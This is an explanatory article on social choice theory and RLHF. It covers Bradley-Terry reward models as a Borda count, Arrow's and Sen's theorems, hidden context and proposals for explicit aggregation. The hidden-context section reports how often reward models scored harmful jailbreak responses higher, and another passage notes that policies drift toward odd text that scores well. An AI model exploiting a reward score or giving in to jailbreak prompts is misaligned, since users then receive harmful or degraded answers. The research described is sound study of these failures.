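# Social choice and language model alignment: can preferences over generated text be aggregated?

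## How human comparisons train a model, and what social choice theory studies

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Training on a very large body of text makes it fluent, but it may still continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further, and for part of that training they hire people to read its responses and mark which ones are better. This work belongs to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend.

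The people who rate the responses often disagree. They may differ on whether the answer to a medical question should be blunt or gentle, or whether a joke about religion is harmless. The developer still trains only one model, so training combines their judgments into one. Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, studies how individual preferences become a collective decision. Its founders had elections and economic policy in mind. Since about 2023, researchers have used it to analyze how training handles disagreement and to propose alternatives.

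### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported an early success with text. Models trained with RLHF on Reddit posts wrote better summaries than models ten times their size that had only imitated examples. OpenAI later used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

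RLHF begins with a model that can already give a passable answer to a prompt, the text that a user sends it. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator, a person whose judgments are used in training, picks the better one. Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method uses comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula. The chosen response is not necessarily good, since the responses may both be wrong and the annotator only picks the less wrong one.

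Some interfaces also record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. In early work on its Claude models, Anthropic had annotators rate each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Before training, it reduced each rating to which response was preferred, as most developers do, so the strength of the preference was lost. Annotators also have to follow detailed instructions on what counts as helpful, truthful or harmless. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course that outsiders normally never see these instructions.

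No developer can put every response in front of a person, since the model writes enormous numbers of them during training. The comparisons therefore go into a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It ties the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ to the difference between their scores:

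P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sign ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

Training the reward model means searching for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimize as

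L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

with one term for each comparison, where y⁺ is the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that the annotator rejected. A term is small (0.13) when the chosen response leads by two points and large (2.13) when it trails by two.

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and seven choose the first. Widening the gap between the scores in the first response's favor lowers seven terms of the sum and raises the other three. The sum is smallest when σ of the gap equals 0.7, so minimizing it turns the seven-to-three split into a score gap of log(7/3), or about 0.85.

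Real data are much sparser than this. The comparisons cover a tiny part of what a model could write, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Halpern and colleagues identify three kinds of extrapolation: from judged responses to new ones, from the developer's prompts to everyone else's, and from the hired annotators to the wider population of users.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, with the score as its reward. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

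E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π₀. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under π₀. The number β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so their penalty has weight 1/β. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift toward strange text that scores well but is unlike anything the annotators read.

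If training reaches the optimum exactly, the result has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In words, the policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of the score. If the starting model writes only the two responses the ten annotators compared, each half the time, then with β = 1 the trained model gives the first response 70% of the time, matching the annotators' split. With β = 0.1, the ratio between the two responses becomes (7/3)^10, and the response that three in ten annotators preferred appears about once in 4,800 answers. Halpern and colleagues warn of this effect. A small gap in scores can shift a lot of probability, so an aggregation mistake that looks minor in the reward model can be large in the trained model.

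A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the pull toward the starting model.

Human comparisons are now one source of training signal among several. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists three methods: imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. Even in preference training, another AI model often does the comparing. Lambert describes AI feedback as the default by now in *Lecture 7*. Price is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. The leading companies still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive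 advantage, though nobody outside them knows how much of their data comes from humans. The human workforce is still large. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models. Written principles have also replaced some of the annotators' work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which dates from 2022, a model judges responses against a list of principles. This doesn't remove the disagreement, because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, somebody still has to decide which principles go on the list and what happens when two of them conflict.

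### Alternatives, profiles and rules

A problem in social choice theory starts with a set of alternatives and a group of people, each of whom ranks the alternatives from best to worst, perhaps with ties. The list of everyone's rankings is called a preference profile. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective result, which may be a full ranking or only a winner.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes the common voting rules as follows. Under plurality, each voter names a favorite and the alternative with the most votes wins. The Borda count gives each alternative zero points for last place and one more for each step up, then adds the points over all voters. Condorcet methods look for an alternative that beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote. These rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose three of five voters rank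 the alternatives A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A wins under plurality and also beats B and C in separate majority votes. But the Borda count gives A six points and B seven, so B wins, because no voter ranks B last while two rank A last. Each result is correct under its own rule, but the rules give weight to different things, so someone has to choose between them.

The modern theory dates from 1950, when the economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked whether any rule could combine individual preferences well. The alternatives in his theory are social states, which he defined most precisely as "a complete description of the amount of each type of commodity" that every individual holds, together with the labor each performs, the resources that go into each kind of production, and the amounts of collective activities such as city services,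 diplomacy, and putting up statues. Social states are mutually exclusive, so a society ends up in only one of them, and all its members live in it.

A description this complete covers other people's lives too, so a person's ranking of social states can include opinions about them. Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which add standards of fairness and whatever else they care about, and he took values as the input to the collective decision. He admitted that the distinction is not sharp, since someone may enjoy a neighbor's well-kept lawn almost as much as their own. Many people feel that preferences about matters that are none of one's business should not count. Arrow did not dispute this, but he insisted that deciding which preferences those are is itself a value judgment. The formal framework treats a homeowner's dislike of factory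 smoke over the garden the same way as that person's dislike of a foreign religion.

Arrow was stricter about information, allowing a rule to use only people's rankings and not how strongly they feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), this was because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's when the two have no common unit.

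### The cycle and the theorem

Even with only three people and three alternatives, majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. For example, person 1 ranks A over B over C, person 2 ranks B over C over A, and person 3 ranks C over A over B. They vote on each pair in turn.

| Vote | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
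| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| A or C | A | C | C | C, two to one |

Each of the three has consistent preferences, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it cannot rank the options. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would prefer the same other option. If they vote in rounds, the order decides the outcome. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C; if it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

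One might hope that the fault lies with majority voting and that a cleverer rule would avoid it. Arrow proved otherwise. In the form that has since become standard, his theorem uses five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile, whatever people turn out to prefer.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
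- Unanimity, or weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking puts it higher too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking matches on every profile, whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

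With more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five. (Arrow's 1950 list looked a little different. In place of unanimity he required that an alternative never lose ground by rising in someone's ranking, and that no collective verdict be fixed in advance. Together with independence, these imply unanimity.)

Independence is the hardest of the five conditions to grasp without an example. Arrow's example has three voters, four candidates called x, y, z and w, and a count that gives four points for first place down to one for last. Two voters rank the candidates x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with ten points, ahead of z with eight, but if y leaves the race, x and z tie. A variant that fits the condition more closely keeps all four candidates and changes only where the voters rank y. The first two voters move y below z, and the third moves y above x. No voter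 has changed the order of x and z, yet z now wins by ten points to nine. The points count therefore violates independence, although it never produces a cycle. Majority voting on pairs satisfies independence but can produce cycles.

Arrow's proof for two people shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and the rule puts x above y. By independence, it must do so whenever they disagree in this way. Now suppose person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks y, z, x. The rule puts x above y, as before, and y above z, because both people agree. A ranking without cycles must then put x above z. But the two people disagree about x and z, so the rule has again followed person 1. Repeating this step for other pairs shows that the rule follows person 1 on all of them, which makes person 1 a dictator. The only other possibility is that every disagreement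 ends in a tie, which also fails. If person 1 ranks x, y, z and person 2 ranks z, x, y, then x ties with z and z ties with y, so x should tie with y, although both people prefer x.

Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that people could question them. In a good deal of later work, theorists drop one of the conditions to see what becomes possible. Researchers disagree about whether the theorem is relevant to language models at all.

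### One score and many annotators

RLHF turns the choices of many people into a single ranking of responses, so it works as an aggregation rule even if nobody designed it as one. Its users have mostly assumed instead, as Halpern and colleagues describe, that responses have a true quality, that annotators perceive it imperfectly, and that the reward model recovers it by averaging out their errors. On this view, annotators are interchangeable and their disagreement is noise. Many developers act on it by taking the majority vote on each pair before training and discarding the minority's labels.

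In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, two hired raters who compared the same pair of responses made the same pick only about 73% of the time, according to Naru News' explainer *What is a reward model in AI?*. If every pair divided the raters in the same proportion, that would mean a split of about 84 to 16. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or haste, and some from raters wanting different things, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

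The score also does not distinguish annotator error from disagreement. The seven-to-three split could arise because all ten annotators share one standard and each has a 30% chance of misapplying it to a close case. It could also arise because seven firmly want a direct answer and three just as firmly want a cautious one, and each would make the same choice again tomorrow. Both cases produce the same labels and the same fitted gap of 0.85. The gap estimates how clearly one response is better if the annotators share a standard, but otherwise it is a vote tally that looks like a measure of quality. It does not measure how much anyone cares in either case, because the labels do not record that.

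Suppose Condorcet's three voters are annotators who compare every pair of the responses A, B and C. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, so under the Bradley-Terry formula A should score log 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than B. For the same reason, B should score 0.69 higher than C, and C 0.69 higher than A. No three scores can satisfy all of these conditions, because the differences around a cycle must sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, and the reward model then predicts an even chance for every pair. Three annotators who saw no difference between the responses and flipped coins would, on average, produce the same scores.

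The learned score also reflects more than disagreement between people. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen. Training combines all of these into one score, which the developer then optimizes hard. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions the resulting ranking is that of a Borda count. This leaves open how the score relates to the people who supplied the labels, and what it represents when they disagree.

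## The view that social choice theory should guide alignment

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF is already a vote, under a rule that nobody chose. When annotators hold different views, they say, fitting a single reward becomes "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". They want developers to choose the rule openly, drawing on social choice theory, which has compared such rules for decades. The paper grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, and its twelve authors come from computer science, philosophy, mathematics and AI development.

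Their example of how far voting rules can disagree has 23 voters and three alternatives.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots elect a different alternative under each of three respectable rules. C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, removes C and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these majorities, A's over B, and so elects B.

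Conitzer and colleagues expect that choosing the voters and the voting rule deliberately will make the system fairer and easier for the public to accept. They also expect more accurate feedback on questions of fact, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

A more varied group of evaluators could make the system's behavior inconsistent. Suppose everyone agrees that a model should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator finds a certain answer safe but unhelpful, another finds it helpful but unsafe, and a third finds it both safe and helpful. A majority then thinks the answer is safe, a majority thinks it is helpful, and a majority thinks the model should not give it. Conitzer and colleagues treat this as a reason to use social choice theory, since theorists have long studied the problem and have remedies for it. One remedy is to consider only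 consistent sets of verdicts and choose the one closest to what the evaluators reported.

Their position paper reports no experiments, so the gains in fairness and acceptance are predictions. Its diagnosis has still spread. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review collective decision rules that computers learn from data. They treat training objectives in general as implicit aggregation rules, which developers often adopt without asking whether the rules are good.

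### The decisions behind the vote

Conitzer and colleagues go through the decisions that such a vote requires. Developers already make all of them, mostly by default.

One decision is what people vote on. Annotators usually choose between a few responses, but the alternatives could also be all possible responses to the prompt, or probability distributions over responses, since a language model answers with some randomness. On a controversial question, a voting rule could select several responses and the model could present them as a list. In principle, people could even vote on the network's parameters, though nobody could judge those by looking at them.

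Another question is who votes. The stakeholders are all the people the system will affect, but developers have mostly reached a small, convenient part of them through labor platforms such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample with the methods used for citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect or appoint people to give feedback for them. Small children and animals would need someone to speak on their behalf.

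The form of the feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable in training. A form can easily meet two of these criteria and miss the third. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative, but the training methods of 2024 could not use them directly. Sorting responses alphabetically is natural and usable but reveals nothing about people's values.

The main proposal is to add an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. In the basic process, one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, and this ranking goes straight into the training data. In the new version, each member of a jury ranks the responses, a voting rule combines these rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the collective ranking. The rest of the training stays the same. The obvious drawback is the extra annotation, because a jury of nine has to supply nine rankings instead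 of one.

Another version needs fewer human labels because it predicts people's ratings. The developer trains a model to estimate how a person with certain characteristics would rate a response. The developer then assembles a large set of imaginary evaluators whose characteristics match those of the stakeholders, predicts a rating from each, and combines the ratings by an explicit rule. This simulated vote could even replace reinforcement learning. Each time a user sent a prompt, the language model would write many candidate responses, and the system would return the winner. Both approaches depend on how accurate the predictions are for people and prompts unlike those in the training data.

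The aggregation rule also affects how honestly people answer. Suppose three evaluators rate a response from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the average. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third answers honestly, the average is 5, but a dishonest 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to the rating that evaluator wants. If the developer takes the median instead, lying doesn't help, because the middle rating is 6 either way. The median prevents this manipulation only because each evaluator here wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, for choices among arbitrary alternatives, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards an insincere vote.

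Conitzer and colleagues do not require alignment to copy democratic elections exactly. Elections count all ballots equally, but the paper leaves open whether a developer might have good reason to give experienced evaluators more weight.

### Bradley-Terry training as a Borda count

The claim that RLHF is already a vote rests on a short proof linking it to the Borda count. In the proof, annotators compare every pair of n possible responses to a single prompt equally often. If p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b, then the Borda score of a is the average of p(a, b) over its n − 1 rivals. This is the chance that a random annotator prefers a to a randomly drawn rival. If every annotator has a full ranking, this score orders the responses exactly as Borda's points do.

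The theorem needs two idealizations. The comparisons are unlimited, so that training has access to the exact shares, and the reward model can give each response any score at all, independently of the others. Each pair then contributes this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

−p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a))

As r(a) increases, the term changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), which is the share that the scores predict minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out over all of a's rivals, so

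Σ p(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summing over every b other than a.

The left side is n − 1 times the Borda score of response a. Training therefore makes each response's predicted total of wins equal to its actual total, but does not have to get each share right.

To see that a higher total means a higher score, add 1/2 to both sides, as if each response had also been in a tie with itself. Since σ(0) = 1/2, the right side becomes f(r(a)), where

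f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)), summing over all n responses.

The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t because each of its terms does. So r(a) is higher than r(b) exactly when a has a higher Borda score than b.

Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929 in a paper on ranking the players in a tournament. Bradley and Terry, Ford, Daniels and Jech rediscovered or restated it over the following decades, all assuming that the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices correctly. According to Halpern and colleagues, whose survey traces this history, Anderson and three co-authors published the theorem in nearly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied it to RLHF.

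In a variant of the earlier five-voter example, 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A gets 55% against each rival, so its Borda score is 0.55. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages to 0.725. C gets 45% against A and 0% against B, which averages to 0.225. B therefore receives the highest reward, although a majority ranks A first. If A's score is set to 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.53 and C a score of −0.99, and the win rates these scores predict differ considerably from the actual ones.

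| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The errors cancel for each response, as the equation requires. A's actual shares add up to 110%, and so do its predicted ones. But the reward model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A.

If C is removed from the sample, A wins with a Borda score of 0.55 to B's 0.45, a gap of 0.20, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. This violates Arrow's independence condition, and later training magnifies the effect. If the starting model writes the responses equally often and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model writes B about 200 times as often as A when C is in the sample, but A about seven times as often as B when it isn't.

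B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrower majority backs strongly, and they report the standard criticism that it favors bland ones. A, the majority's favorite, also has a claim, and some developers make it the winner without noticing. If they train only on the majority's label for each pair, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. A wins two, B one and C none. Keeping only the majority labels looks like data cleaning, but it changes the voting rule and, in this case, changes the winner from B to A. This is the best evidence for Conitzer and colleagues' case, because it shows how easily a developer can make a collective decision without knowing it.

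The result can also depend on how often each pair is compared. If annotators see A against B five times as often as each of the other pairs, A comes out ahead even with C in the sample. The mix of pairs in the data is then effectively part of the voting rule, though few developers would think of it that way.

Real training also departs from the theorem's ideal conditions. Data are limited, and the effect is visible on Arena, a public site where users choose between responses from two anonymous models and the same kind of fit ranks the models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes per pair, and that the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. With margins that small, two identical copies of one model have been ranked several places apart. The equivalence also depends on the method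 of fitting. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) examines a ranking based on the long-run behavior of a random process that moves between the items. That ranking can reverse the Borda order when people's choices deviate from the Bradley-Terry model, and the deviation needed shrinks as the number of items grows. Finally, the scores in a real reward model all depend on shared parameters, which can reverse even a unanimous preference. RLHF therefore approximates the Borda count under good conditions, but a developer cannot rely on getting it exactly.

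### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the theorem to study "hidden context", which is anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is hidden context because developers pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. Lapses of attention and the standard that an annotator had in mind are also hidden context.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A minority badly needs that information. The comparisons record only which response each student prefers, so the reward model learns to favor responses that leave the grant out, although mentioning it would do more good on average.

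Disagreement does not always cause this problem. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value, so treating disagreement as noise is harmless, at least for the ranking.

It would be natural to suppose that the remaining trouble comes from majorities outvoting needier minorities, but Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case without any such conflict. Response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. Response a has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and it also beats each rival by 60% to 40%. Its Borda score is nonetheless only 0.60, against 0.65 for b, because b beats c more often than a does. (Their own figures are 0.57 and 0.60, since they count each response as tying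 with itself.)

Annotators can also exploit the rule. In the 55/45 example, the majority can get its favorite by pretending to prefer C to B. B's Borda score then falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.55.

As a partial remedy, they proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model returns a range of possible values for a response, with probabilities, instead of a single number. The range is represented either as a bell curve with a mean and a variance or as probabilities for ten fixed values. A wide spread suggests that people, or standards, disagree about the response. In a small artificial test, each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Alternatives below 0.8 were worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Ordinary training followed the Borda scores instead of the average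 values, although an alternative worth 0.9 on average has the same Borda score as one worth 0.4. Distributional preference learning correctly reported a wide spread for alternatives from 0.8 upward.

The main experiment used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The two parts contained different kinds of prompts, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To prevent this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. They then trained reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one. The table shows how often each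 reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
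| Bell curve, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, both, ranked by low estimate | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, both, ranked by low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low estimate is the value that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. Ranking by this estimate reduced the failures, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking by the mean of the learned distribution did worse than the ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from changing the aggregation rule, not from learning a distribution alone. The new rule gives the less favorable standard much more influence.

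The method also detected the mixture of standards without being given any information about it. In the bell-curve version, the responses themselves, rather than hidden context, explained 89% of the variation in value with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both.

These results are from 2023, and they concern the scores of small reward models, not the behavior of chatbots trained on them. The disagreement was also artificial, since it was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different values, and a model supplied half of the labels. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. The experiment is closer to moral aggregation. It shows that one score can hide a conflict,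 but gives little evidence of how much real annotators disagree.

### Baum's objection

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) objects to this whole approach. A journal accepted the article in 2017, before chatbots trained with RLHF existed, and it responds to proposals for an AI to take its ethics from society instead of from its designers. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view for the AI to find, because the result depends on standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers find out what those views are), and aggregation (how they combine them). Designers have to settle all three before the process starts. A vote can change who votes next time, as when men voted to enfranchise women, but someone must decide beforehand who takes part in the first vote.

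Each decision can greatly change the outcome. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust, and one study found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how strongly people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ranged from −6%, meaning people value the future more than the present, to infinity, meaning they don't value it at all. The range was this wide partly because the studies used different methods. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it, illustrates the effect of aggregation. It soon became obscene because a vocal minority talked to it the most.

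Baum concludes that designers cannot use social choice to avoid taking ethical positions. Appealing to the wisdom of crowds does not help either, since judging the crowd's answer to be better requires an independent standard. Standing, measurement and aggregation deserve more attention than whether a system uses social choice at all.

Much of this is compatible with what Conitzer and colleagues propose. Their questions about who gives feedback, in what form, and which rule combines it are nearly the same as Baum's three, and they present them as decisions for people to make and defend rather than leave to a vote. The objection works against designers who hope to avoid these decisions, but Conitzer and colleagues do not hope to. Designers using RLHF cannot avoid them anyway, since they settle standing by recruiting annotators on Upwork, measurement by asking them to pick one of two responses,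 and aggregation by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss. Baum also concedes that designers who build in a fixed ethical view face similar choices, such as whether the welfare of future generations counts, and that social choice at least reduces how far designers impose their own views.

The harder part of the objection is that somebody has to choose the rule, and social choice theory does not determine who. It can establish which rules satisfy which conditions, but not whether A or B ought to win in the 55/45 example. Someone who knows the ballots of the 23 voters can produce any winner by choosing among three reputable rules. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, warns that people could deliberately manipulate standing, measurement and aggregation. It recommends ethical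 standards for telling good manipulation from bad and governance to enforce them, and it leaves open using something other than social choice. Choosing the rule in public does not prevent such manipulation, but it gives outsiders an explicit choice to contest, which they lack while the rule is a by-product of a loss function.

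## The view that no aggregation can succeed

Even if Baum's objection is right, some rules could still be better than others. A more radical view is that theorems rule out any good rule for combining conflicting judgments. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, was among the first to argue this about RLHF. Mishra concludes that even if the annotators are a fair sample of the users, no voting protocol can align one system with everybody, so developers should build models for narrower groups.

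Mishra's first argument applies Arrow's theorem, with annotators as the voters and responses as the alternatives, so a rule that meets the other conditions makes one annotator a dictator. Mishra adds that non-dictatorship is a weak condition, since a process in which two annotators decided everything would meet it and still be undemocratic. Developers must therefore give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and two developers with identical annotators can end up with different models because they gave up different ones. For this reason Mishra wants developers to state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model and how it was made.

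Asking only for a good answer from a chatbot, rather than a full ranking, doesn't help much, because, as Conitzer and colleagues note, a similar theorem holds for rules that only pick a winner. Tolerating occasional cycles, an option *Classification aggregation* (2026) describes, doesn't work either, according to Elchanan Mossel's quantitative version of Arrow's theorem. If all rankings are equally likely, a rule that satisfies independence and produces cycles only very rarely must be close to a dictatorship or to a rule that largely ignores the voters.

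### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem from the economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen showed that no rule can satisfy unrestricted domain, unanimity and minimal liberalism together. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of alternatives that differ only in that person's private affairs, such as the color of their walls. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and it applies even to rules that only choose an alternative rather than rank them all.

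Sen's example of two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* can be adapted to chatbot responses. Suppose Anna and Ben use the same chatbot, and the developer has to decide whose replies will contain crude jokes.

| Option | Anna's replies | Ben's replies |
|---|---|---|
| x | crude | clean |
| y | clean | crude |
| z | clean | clean |

Anna ranks the options z, x, y. She dislikes crude jokes, but she would rather put up with them herself than let Ben enjoy them. Ben ranks the options x, y, z, because he likes the jokes but would like it even more if Anna had to read them. Options x and z differ only in Anna's replies, so Anna decides between them and chooses z. Options y and z differ only in Ben's replies, so Ben decides and chooses y. These choices put y above z and z above x, yet both Anna and Ben prefer x to y. If the developer picks z, it overrides Ben about his own replies,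 and if it picks x, it overrides Anna about hers. If it picks y, it rejects x, which they both prefer.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices in Sen's story are not independent, since at most one person can read the book. A chatbot has no such limit and could tell crude jokes to both people. But adding that option does not change the result, because it differs from y only in Anna's replies, and Anna would reject it.

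Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and that any model trained this way will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". But the theorem shows only that every rule fails for some combinations of preferences. If Anna and Ben cared only about their own replies, for example, y would suit them both perfectly.

Mishra's example does not produce the paradox. Two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. Annotator A's order is "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and annotator B's is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". They agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", so a model that answers "not fascist" violates neither unanimity nor any of the rights Mishra assigns. It is also hard to see why a statement about a party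 should be anyone's private affair. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) argues more generally that minimal liberalism is sensible when the alternatives specify personal matters. Applied to state surveillance, minimal liberalism would give at least two people dictatorial power over some part of it.

Narrower models do not escape the theorem either. If the developer gives Anna a clean model and Ben a crude one, the result is y, which both rank below x. Separate models protect each person's say over their own replies but give up unanimity. That may well be the right choice, particularly when the unanimous preference comes from meddling, but it is still one of the three options that Sen's theorem leaves.

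### Groups with no acceptable answer in common

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, a position paper, argue that universal moral alignment is impossible in principle. Their model has groups instead of individual voters. In each context c, a group g finds an action a either acceptable, M_g(c, a) = 1, or unacceptable, M_g(c, a) = 0. A policy π achieves universal moral alignment if every action it might take is acceptable to every group:

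π(a | c) > 0 implies M_g(c, a) = 1 for all g

Their main result is that no single policy can do this under three assumptions: each group judges consistently, at least two groups disagree about some action in some context, and every action the model takes is acceptable to at least one group. The third assumption is meant to rule out empty answers.

As stated, the assumption about disagreement is too weak for the result. Suppose one group accepts answers a and b and another accepts b and c. They disagree about a and c, but a model that always answers b satisfies both. The proof needs a context in which no action is acceptable to everyone, and the proposition does refer to moral frameworks that are "irreconcilably disjoint" in some contexts. With that assumption added, the result is certain, but it follows directly from the definition, since someone will object to whatever the model does. How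 often such contexts occur is an empirical question, and the paper offers no data on it. The ban on empty answers doesn't settle the question either, because it allows a polite refusal if at least one group approves of it.

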